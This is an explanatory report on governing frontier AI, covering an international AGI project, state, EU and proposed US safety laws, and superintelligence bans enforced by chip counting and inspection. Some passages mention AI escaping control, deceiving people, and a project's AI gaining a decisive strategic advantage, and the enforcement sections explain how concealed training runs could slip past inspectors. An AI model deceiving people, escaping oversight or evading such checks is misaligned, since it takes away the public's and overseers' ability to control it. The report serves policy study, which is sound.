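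The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise manage. This would bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill would accept in return for a lead large enough to let the project pause and resume development. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* forbids members to train any other model above 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's approval. Non-member countries that respected the limit would receive a share of the profits and access to some models, while those that broke it would lose all AI-related trade.

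The United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. A further 10% would go to all countries in good standing. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries could vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

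The second condition matters because, if companies bought the whole 23% and their shares were not counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and could reach two-thirds by itself. Only the founders could then block it, and any four of them would be enough. Major decisions include choosing the company, setting limits on the AI's goals, deploying a model and releasing its weights. Starting a training run is not on the list, so it seems that the United States could order one alone if it followed a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes.

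MacAskill adds physical safeguards in case the United States breaks the agreement. Half the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have switches that could shut the centres down. The project would also encrypt the model's weights so that no founder could unlock them alone. For example, a method called Shamir's secret sharing could split the key among nine founders so that any six could recover it together, while five would learn nothing about it. However, a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and half of the project's computers would be in the United States. MacAskill also concedes that the United States might refuse the switches. As an alternative, he suggests that each founder could own a share of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

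The arrangement would be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat is an encouraging precedent. The United States began with 61% of the votes under an interim agreement, and the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped every member at 40%. But the Americans needed other countries as partners and customers for a satellite network. A government with superintelligence might need neither, and in that case would have much less reason to renegotiate.

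### Separating pre-training from everything else

Hadshar and Davidson sketch a design that centralises only one stage of AI development. A single, closely watched body would do all the pre-training and test the resulting models for catastrophic dangers. Beyond that, it could do only the later training that those two tasks required. At least half a dozen private companies would adapt its models to particular uses, build products and compete to sell them.

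This would end the race to train ever larger models, at least within the West, and the public would still have a choice of suppliers. The central body could not charge customers monopoly prices or spend the profits on political influence. It would resemble an electricity grid that many retailers use, with the important difference that the central body would become more intelligent by running its system.

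The weak point of this design is that the body's staff would always have better AI than anyone else, because the body could use AI agents for its own research and would have to share only models close to its best. Outsiders would have to trust the monitors to notice any misuse. Whoever decided which companies received the models could favour some over others. The companies could also go on racing in the later stages of training, which provide part of a model's ability. Hadshar and Davidson present the design as a promising idea that needs more work.

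### The power to decide what happens next

The main objection to a single project is that it could decide the future for everyone. MacAskill and Hadshar set out the reasoning themselves. The first project to build AGI must choose the AGI's goals and rules, and the project's governing board would probably keep the final say. If the AI then improved itself quickly enough, the project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that it could dominate the world. It could automate the economy, build an army, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from building a rival system. The project alone would then decide whether to give that power back.

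They think a private company is the least likely to become a world government in this way, because the state it operates in could watch it and take it over. A national project would have no state above it, though foreign countries could still threaten war or cut off its chips. An international project could control the whole chip supply and would have fewer powerful countries outside it. Shared control therefore lets members restrain one another but weakens the outside restraints on the group. Thiel's fear of a world with no outside left applies more to an international project than to any company.

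MacAskill and Hadshar still think that if a world government may emerge by accident, several democracies should run it. If one member turned authoritarian, the others could resist. MacAskill and Hadshar would not give every country an equal say, partly because many people favour autocracy. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. MacAskill has since become more hesitant about an international project. He now gives more weight to the possibility that AI self-improvement will be fairly modest and that companies will have commercial reasons to solve the control problem.

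Other safeguards restrict what a project may do with its own AI. MacAskill's treaty would let the founders ban any model that is loyal to one person or country, and Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal would require a board's approval for certain uses inside the project. Both depend on outsiders being able to find out what the project is doing, which is why Kokotajlo's main objection is to secrecy.

In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Kokotajlo predicted that by default only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the first AGI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. He thought these groups would most likely end up with an AI they wrongly believed to be safe. If the AI did obey them, they would have unprecedented power over everyone else. Involving the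 White House might make matters worse, because a president who knew about the secret project would treat a whistleblower as a traitor.

Kokotajlo used to think that openness would encourage reckless competitors, but he came to believe that they would race almost as hard without it. The Manhattan Project's secrecy kept Congress uninformed but did not stop the Soviet Union from learning about the work. He would keep the weights secret and publish most of what outsiders need to judge the danger. Under his proposal, developers would report what their internal models can do, let at least 10,000 outside researchers test those models under supervision, and publish a safety case that their employees were free to criticise.

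This is hard to reconcile with the security argument for a single project, because each of the 10,000 outside researchers is another person a spy could approach. Supervised access to a model is much less dangerous than possession of its weights, but a government that had centralised AI to keep it from China would probably be reluctant to allow even supervised access.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since proposed a way to slow down without a single project. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, describes what they think governments should do. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 under a deal each can verify, and they make their AI research visible to each other. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries. MacAskill's proposal also aims to gain time at the most dangerous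 stage, but it relies on partners sharing control of one organisation rather than on rivals watching one another.

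## How a safety regulator would work and what would limit its power

The laws passed so far give regulators far less power than a single project would have. California and New York require developers to publish and report information, and the European Union can also take a model off its market. Several American proposals would let the government stop a model. They differ mainly in who decides and who can reverse the decision.

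### The laws already passed

California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, issue a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. A company decides what goes into its plan but must follow it. If it breaks the plan, misses a report or makes a false statement, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law gives no official the power to stop a model. Its fines are small for a company with billions in revenue, so it relies mostly on publicity.

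New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final law. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, described it as requiring companies to take "appropriate" precautions against disasters that kill more than 100 people or do over $1 billion in damage, with penalties of $10 million to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The final law drops the general duty and cuts the maximum penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The attorney general can sue for penalties, but New York cannot use the law to stop a model.

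The European Union's AI Act applies to any general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever its developer is based. Developers must document their models, summarise the training data and adopt a copyright policy. If a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that it poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also test the model, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine one that refuses. Developers can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts. The Commission can already block a model's release in the EU, but it cannot stop an American company from training one in the United States.

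### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Outside evaluators would test the models for the four hazards in Amodei's June essay, and the government could block a model that failed. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months. To stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggested rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. They would therefore deter large companies more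 than California's fines do.

The financial test spares small companies, but it would also exempt a company that trained a dangerous model cheaply. Anthropic expects the compute needed for dangerous models to fall, and suggests adding a threshold based on what a model can do. A capability threshold would give officials more discretion, because experts disagree about how capable a model is, while its training compute is easy to calculate.

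By October the company had turned the framework into a draft bill with a narrow power to block models. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the danger would have to be foreseeable, imminent and large enough to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a danger to the Commerce Department, which would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the main House bill. Imminence would be hard to prove for biological weapons, because a model could help someone months before an attack without officials knowing.

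Amodei's pacing essays deal more with speed. In September he proposed three steps. Each company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then try to bring in authoritarian states. Anthropic took the first step alone and in October agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, assess its models and safety practices. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Outsiders could hardly have measured this from published documents.

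The November essay sets out five principles for legislation, which Amodei describes as an early outline. Developers would have to:

1. assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents;
2. submit models to testing by a government agency or licensed outside bodies, with the government able to block a model that presents an unacceptable risk;
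3. give embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have;
4. wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones;
5. hold back a model that reaches a capability threshold until its safeguards match, or have the government block it.

The waiting period would start at 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are median results from a model built by Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, and they are highly uncertain. They also assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei would apply it only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it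 by improving its models in small steps. Researchers could also keep working with older models during the wait.

Lifland thinks the government can't avoid disputed judgements about which models to block while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would still give it the power to block them, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits. To slow AI down, he prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors would have to distinguish research from other work, but not decide whether a safeguard was good enough.

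### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed American proposal. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July, and the House sent it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a vote in December. The bill will have to be reintroduced if the current Congress does not pass it before ending on 3 January. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a separate bill on catastrophic risks.

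The FRONTIER Act has three tiers of requirements. Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when releasing a frontier model and report critical incidents within 72 hours. "Large" developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit of whether they follow it. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period, must also hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether the framework is good enough.

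A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. The power to raise them addresses one fear in the argument about tyranny, that a fixed threshold will eventually apply to universities and hobbyists. But if better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, only Congress could extend the rules to cover it.

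The evaluator must report at least every six months on whether the developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks, which leaves much to the evaluator's judgement. The developer must reply within 14 days but does not have to follow the evaluator's recommendations unless later regulations require it to.

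The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to stop training, releasing or internally using a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could act without a referral from an evaluator and, at first, without going to a judge. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years.

### Regulation without one central regulator

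Several designs are meant to make AI safer without letting one office judge every model. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. Competition would reward better and cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw the licences of regulators that failed. Amodei's June essay lists this proposal as an option. The FRONTIER Act adopts part of the proposal, since each would-be evaluator proposes its own tests and the Under Secretary decides whether they are adequate.

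The weakness is that disasters are too rare to show which regulators are good. If one regulator holds the chance of catastrophe to 1 in 1,000 a year and another lets it rise to 1 in 100, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in ten years is about 99% under the first and 90% under the second. The government would therefore have to judge the regulators' methods, which requires much of the expertise it had hoped to leave to them. The FRONTIER Act also makes evaluators immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, unless their wilful misconduct kills or seriously injures someone. Immunity may attract more evaluators, but it leaves the threat of losing a licence as the main check on careless ones.

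Dean Ball, a policy writer who later helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, proposed a voluntary form of safety regulation in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies to set standards and certify developers that met them. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers caused with their models. No official could forbid a company from building a model, and a company that disliked one body's standards could join another or do without the protection.

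The protection has to be valuable enough to make companies join, and it is most valuable to a company whose models are easy to misuse. Private bodies could compete for such companies by asking little of them. Victims would then find it harder to sue and might be no safer. The design also leaves out any developer that chooses not to join. By October 2025 Ball was proposing something simpler in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. *Be It Enacted* would keep ordinary liability, require large developers to publish their approach to safety, and stop states from passing certain kinds of AI law for three years.

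A third approach relies on lawsuits and compulsory insurance. An insurer would inspect a developer's safeguards before covering it and charge more if they were poor, so a careless company would pay for the risk before anyone was hurt. But the premium reflects only what the insurer might have to pay. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $1 billion a year. If the policy pays out at most $10 billion, a fair premium for that risk is $10 million a year.

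The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested closing this gap with punitive damages in smaller cases that could have been much worse. If 20 such cases happened for every trillion-dollar disaster, a court would need to award about $50 billion in each, which many companies could not pay. Compulsory insurance can also work as a licence, because a developer has to stop if no insurer will cover its model, and there may be no decision that a court could review.

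Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls liability vital but thinks it is not enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned. Amodei also wants both liability and legislation. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from lawsuits, the opposite of what Ball proposed in his framework.

### Whether federal law should replace state law

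Federal pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, would bring regulation closer to a single authority. Developers prefer one set of rules to fifty. But if states can also regulate, they can protect the public when the federal regulator is captured or inactive. The risk of letting states regulate is that the strictest large state sets the rules for the whole country.

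The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new disclosure, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers for catastrophic risks. States could still apply general laws, protect children and regulate how people use AI. State attorneys general could request reports made under the federal law and sue companies that broke it, so the single set of rules would still have several enforcers. The office of Lori Trahan, the Democratic congresswoman who worked on the package with Obernolte, said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would come under federal control, Saxena reported. The package's earlier draft would also have overridden state laws on how developers build models, but only for three years unless Congress renewed the ban. The FRONTIER Act's pre-emption has no end date.

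Anthropic's position on federal pre-emption of state AI laws has shifted. According to The Decoder, in June the company would accept pre-emption only if the federal rules were at least as strict as the states'. Its October draft would override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about frontier safety, but would let federal law override the states on more ordinary matters such as labelling AI-generated content.

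Salib argued in 2025 against overriding state laws before they had caused any problems. He reasoned that the first state safety law could not conflict with others, that later states would probably copy it, and that Congress could still step in if they did not. New York's decision to follow California supports his argument. He also thought that critics were rejecting decent state laws for faults that every law has, such as vague words and limited enforcement budgets, while holding out for a better federal law that nobody was proposing. Congress now has serious proposals but has not passed one.

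### One model from training to refusal

Suppose the FRONTIER Act is law and a very large developer called Larkfield starts training a model. Larkfield needs no permit at this stage, and it alone decides whether to go ahead. It must already have filed a statement of its ownership with the Commerce Department and paid a fee, but the bill gives officials no power to reject a complete statement.

Larkfield chooses an evaluator from those licensed by the Under Secretary, and the evaluator examines the model before release. It concludes that the model could help a novice to make a dangerous pathogen, and that users can easily get round the model's safeguards. Because the evaluator considers the danger imminent, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, but it has no power to block the model. Larkfield replies that textbooks contain the same instructions. If that is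 true, Larkfield has a good defence, because the bill excludes information that people can get in much the same form elsewhere.

The Secretary now decides, after consulting the Under Secretary but without needing that official's agreement. Larkfield is entitled to notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing that there is no time. The bill sets no minimum time for this step. Larkfield's changes do not satisfy the Secretary, who serves a provisional order forbidding release.

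Larkfield has ten days to ask for a hearing and does so on the tenth. The Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. But the Secretary, or someone the Secretary has chosen, hears the case. Larkfield cannot yet go to court, except to argue that the law or the Secretary's authority under it is unconstitutional.

The Secretary must decide by day 40, and the provisional order lapses on day 45. If the Secretary rules against Larkfield on day 40, the Secretary has five days to issue a final order with written reasons. Otherwise, Larkfield may release the model. Larkfield could have shortened the process by asking for a hearing on the first day. The decision would then have been due by day 31, and the provisional order would have lapsed no later than day 38.

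The Secretary issues a final order on day 42, and Larkfield sues in the federal district court in Washington. The court must set a timetable within ten days but has no deadline for its ruling. The order remains in force unless the court suspends it. The judge asks whether the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, which is a much easier test for the Secretary to pass than proving that the model is dangerous. Whoever loses can go to the federal appeals court. Larkfield can also ask the Secretary at any time to lift the order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

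The final order lapses on day 132, but the Secretary can renew it for 90 days at a time, as often as new findings justify it. Competitors may release better models in the meantime, so Larkfield might gain little by winning in court. It therefore has a strong reason to accept whatever conditions the Secretary suggests.

If the Secretary had decided not to act, Larkfield could have released the model at once. The bill lets developers challenge an order, but gives the evaluator and the public no way to challenge a failure to issue one.

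Under other laws, Larkfield would have faced different authorities with different powers. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to convince a judge before it could block the model, and Larkfield could have released it while the department prepared its case. In Europe, the Commission would have told Larkfield to keep the model off the EU market, and Larkfield could have asked an EU court to annul that decision. California or New York could have sued only if Larkfield had broken its reporting duties or, in California, its own plan.

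### Limits on the regulator

The table compares six limits in the three schemes that define a power to stop a model most clearly.

| Limit | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed hazards | Broad, including harm to "society as a whole" | Help with weapons, autonomous attacks and crimes, escape from control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, escape from control |
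| Deadlines for officials | No fixed limit on a withdrawal | 45 days for a provisional order, 30 for a hearing decision | Depends on the judge |
| Published reasons | The Commission must give the developer reasons | Yes for final orders, with redactions | The department must argue its case in court |
| Court review | After the decision | After a final order | Before any suspension |
| Several evaluators | The Commission may appoint outside experts | Yes, with federal licences | Yes, on a federal register |
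| Expiry dates | None | 90 days for final orders, none for the law | None reported |

Amodei's November principles include a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, but leave the details to whoever drafts the law. Anthropic's June framework explicitly requires officials to treat equally capable models alike. The FRONTIER Act has no such explicit rule, but a company could still argue in court that the Secretary had allowed a similar model, since unexplained inconsistency can make an order arbitrary.

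Having several evaluators does little to restrain the Secretary, who can issue an order even if all of them think a model is safe. The June framework allows an order only after a specified violation. This protects developers better from a hostile official, but it protects the public less if the evaluators miss something.

The FRONTIER Act also has a limit not shown in the table. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to stop any other attempt. This limit looks like a response to the Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic in June. But it applies only when that kind of risk is the reason for the restriction, so an official who said the aim was to keep the technology from foreign rivals could still use export controls.

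A law with an expiry date would make Congress decide again whether the regulator had used its powers well. The FRONTIER Act puts a time limit on each order but not on the power to issue orders. The Secretary could keep renewing an order every 90 days without Congress's consent, as long as each renewal came with new written findings and notice to Congress.

The bill limits the government's own use of AI less than it limits other people's. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out any risk from the federal government's lawful activity, and an order can restrict a model for some people and not others. The Secretary could therefore keep a model from the public while the army went on using it.

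## Whether a ban or long pause needs mass surveillance

Barnett and Belrose feared that only a police state could maintain a long pause. People who want to ban superintelligence accept that the ban would have to cover the world and might have to last decades, but they deny that it would require watching the whole population. They would leave most AI alone and enforce the ban at a small number of sites. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make and which usually sit in large data centres.

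ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against artificial superintelligence (ASI), has drafted a ban for Britain. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes the ban as a first step towards an international agreement. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, also argues that Britain should act domestically first and then build a coalition, because no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders expect superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone, has drafted an international agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that inspectors could verify a halt because frontier developers need so many expensive chips.

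### What the proposals forbid

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill in September as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The government will not support it but is considering narrower measures on national security, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

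No company is likely to admit that it is building superintelligence, so the draft also covers the steps that lead there. It makes trying to automate AI research a crime. It also requires the Home Secretary to tell developers how to avoid materially improving a model's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology. If a model gets materially better at any of these, the law presumes a substantial risk of superintelligence, and a developer who unreasonably ignored that risk has committed a crime. New frontier models are usually better at hacking than earlier ones, so the draft would affect much more than superintelligence.

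The American bill has the same feature. In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar published a summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that defined superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. They had narrowed this definition by the time they introduced the bill on 23 September. Their press release, reproduced by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds people across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity.

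But the bill also bans any system with a "precursor" trait, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six it lists is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Others are the capacity to deceive people and to help design weapons of mass destruction, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar says the bill would not pause all AI. Reason replies that the bill would outlaw today's leading models because the sponsors themselves describe today's models as able to automate research, which is a fair reading of the wording it quotes.

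MIRI's agreement would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Two open-weight models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the agreement would prohibit training similar models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training compute it takes to make a dangerous model.

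| | ControlAI's draft | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Superintelligence, reckless work towards it, automated AI research | Superintelligence and any system with a precursor trait | Training above the limit, and research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification |
| Compute threshold | None in the text | A temporary pause above 10²⁵ operations | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitoring above 10²² |
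| Penalties | Up to life in prison; for companies, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | Up to 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" | Sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of the project |
| Enforcing body | Home Secretary | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Council led by the United States and China, with a technical body |

Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* is the source of the figure for the American pause. The pause would last until the new department had written its rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. The bill was still in committee in November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

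### Finding the chips and checking what they do

An H100, the Nvidia chip that many developers used in 2023 and 2024, can do about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP that lasts 90 days therefore needs about 3,200 H100s. They would draw four to five megawatts, as much as several thousand homes, which is hard to hide.

Enforcement would start with counting AI chips. Manufacturers would record where each new one went. To find those already sold, MIRI's coalition would combine sales records with data on electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and the work of intelligence agencies. It would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. These measures would reveal who buys AI chips in bulk, but nothing about people with ordinary computers.

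Sixteen H100s would need about five years to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the sixteen-chip limit makes a banned run impractical in an unmonitored building. But they could complete a run of 10²² FLOP in 18 days. Runs between those two figures need approval, and the authorities might never learn that someone had done one without it.

Many developers rent chips instead of buying them, so ControlAI's draft would make designated suppliers keep a register of customers. For each customer, the supplier would record the amount of computing power and, if known, the purpose. The draft sets no minimum, so a student who rented one chip for an afternoon would be on the register. People who only use a chatbot would not be, because the supplier's customer is the company that runs the chatbot. The Home Secretary could ask to see the register, but officials could use the information only to enforce the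 act.

Inspectors would then visit data centres. Under ControlAI's draft, the Home Secretary authorises these visits without a judge's warrant, and inspectors can demand records and test any AI system they find. They can't enter private homes. This limit protects families, and it works as long as nobody can train a dangerous model at home.

A visit alone would not show what the chips were doing, so inspectors also need a way to check the computation. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described one in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip occasionally stores a short fingerprint of the model weights it is working on, and the developer keeps a record of every training run. Inspectors read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and repeat short stretches of the declared runs to see whether the results match. An undeclared run leaves fingerprints that match no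 record. If an illegal run used 3,200 of a country's million chips, a random check of 1,000 chips would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

The fingerprints do not disclose what anyone typed. However, Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access to the chips until engineers develop tamper-resistant mechanisms that can do the job. Many of those chips would be running AI services for the public, so an inspector who could read their memory could read people's conversations with an AI, which often include medical and personal matters. This is the most serious risk to ordinary users in the early years of a ban. The agreement could reduce it by limiting what the inspectors' equipment can record.

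Countries could also verify a deal by making matched cuts in computing power. The philosopher Toby Ord mentions this option in an interview with Wiblin, along with chips that report their location. If each side switches off the same number of chips, inspectors only have to confirm that those chips are off. They don't have to monitor how the remaining chips are used, but a country could then use those chips for a forbidden training run.

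Some proposals would also let governments switch AI systems off. The American department could order a dangerous model's owner to disconnect or disable it. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which Sobel and more than ten other MPs supported, would let a minister shut down British data centres as a last resort in an emergency. Governments could use these powers without knowing anything about individual users, although a shutdown could cut off all of them at once.

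### How quickly the compute requirement falls

The critics' best argument concerns what happens later. Let C₀ be the training compute that a given capability needs today, and suppose that better methods divide the requirement by g every year. After t years it is

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ.

If C₀ is 10²⁵ FLOP and g is 3, the compute requirement falls to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP after three years and 4 × 10²² after five. A 90-day run that needs 3,200 H100s today would need 13 after five years. That is below MIRI's limit for unmonitored sites, and the chips' electricity use would not attract attention. If those 13 were hidden among a million chips, inspectors who checked 1,000 would have about a 1% chance of finding one. They would have to check more than 200,000 to have the same 96% chance as when the run needed 3,200.

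The value of 3 for g is close to a widely used estimate. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI found in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months since 2012. That makes g about 2.8, with a plausible range from 1.8 to 5.3. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that it was about 4. It may be higher now, because AI has begun to speed up the research.

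Chips also get cheaper. The table shows how long it would be before someone could start a run that reaches, within a year, the capability that 10²⁵ FLOP gives today. The estimates use the 2025 price of an H100, 40% efficiency, and a price of computation that halves every two and a half years, the middle of the range Barnett used.

| Yearly fall in the requirement (g) | Small firm with $500,000 of chips | Household with $5,000 of chips |
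|---|---|---|
| 1 (methods stop improving) | 14 years | 31 years |
| 1.8 | 4.5 years | 10 years |
| 3 | 3 years | 6 years |
| 5.3 | 2 years | 4 years |

These dates are probably too early for households, since cheap chips have little memory and slow connections, and training also takes data and skill. No one knows C₀ for superintelligence, but it is probably above 10²⁵ FLOP, since leading models already exceed that. With g at 3, though, making C₀ ten times larger delays each date by only about 20 months. If superintelligence would take 10²⁷ FLOP today, a household could reach it in nine to ten years instead of six.

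A fixed compute threshold would therefore allow increasingly capable models. To hold capability constant, the authorities would have to lower the threshold as methods improved. At g = 3, MIRI's ban would have to start at 10²² FLOP after about four years, the level at which monitoring starts now. Members of the agreement can change the thresholds, but each reduction would bring universities and small companies under rules written for a few very large companies.

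### Slowing the research

Supporters reply that a halt could change g, because the researchers who lower the compute requirement would have less money and run fewer large experiments. The table suggests that slowing their progress could matter more than controlling the hardware. If methods stopped improving altogether, a household would need about 31 years instead of six.

It is uncertain how much a halt to large training runs would lower g. A compute threshold would not cover the small experiments that worried Barnett, so MIRI's agreement also restricts research. It would prohibit work that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to find violations. Scher and colleagues call the restrictions narrow but say the list could grow.

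Watching researchers is still far from watching everyone, but it seriously harms free inquiry, because the forbidden object is an idea that someone can work out on a laptop and explain in an email. The US government tried to suppress a technical idea in 1979, when it obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had pieced the article together largely from public sources, and the government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. AI methods are easier to rediscover than bomb designs, since anyone can test a method on a small model.

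ControlAI's draft would ban attempts to let AI systems do a substantial part of AI research without a person approving each important stage in advance, but it would not ban papers. The maximum sentence is life, the same as for building superintelligence. A researcher could comply by approving each stage, but proving that someone hadn't would require detailed logs from the laboratory. The offence might take only a few chips, for example if a scientist let an AI agent choose its own experiments overnight.

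The "skinny bill" that Casar wants the next Congress to consider, which would ban only recursive self-improvement, has a similar problem. Inspectors would need to know who or what was doing the research and could not rely on the number of chips, even though the ban sounds more modest than one on superintelligence. Ord also thinks an immediate international deal on self-improvement may be harder to reach than one on superintelligence.

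A research ban would probably slow progress without stopping it. Whether the delay justifies a ban depends on how long it is. If a ban cut g from 3 to 1.8, a small firm would need 4.5 years instead of 3, and a household 10 instead of 6. Few people would accept censorship of computer science for an extra 18 months, but some would for an extra four years if they expected researchers to solve the safety problem in that time.

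### Models already on people's computers

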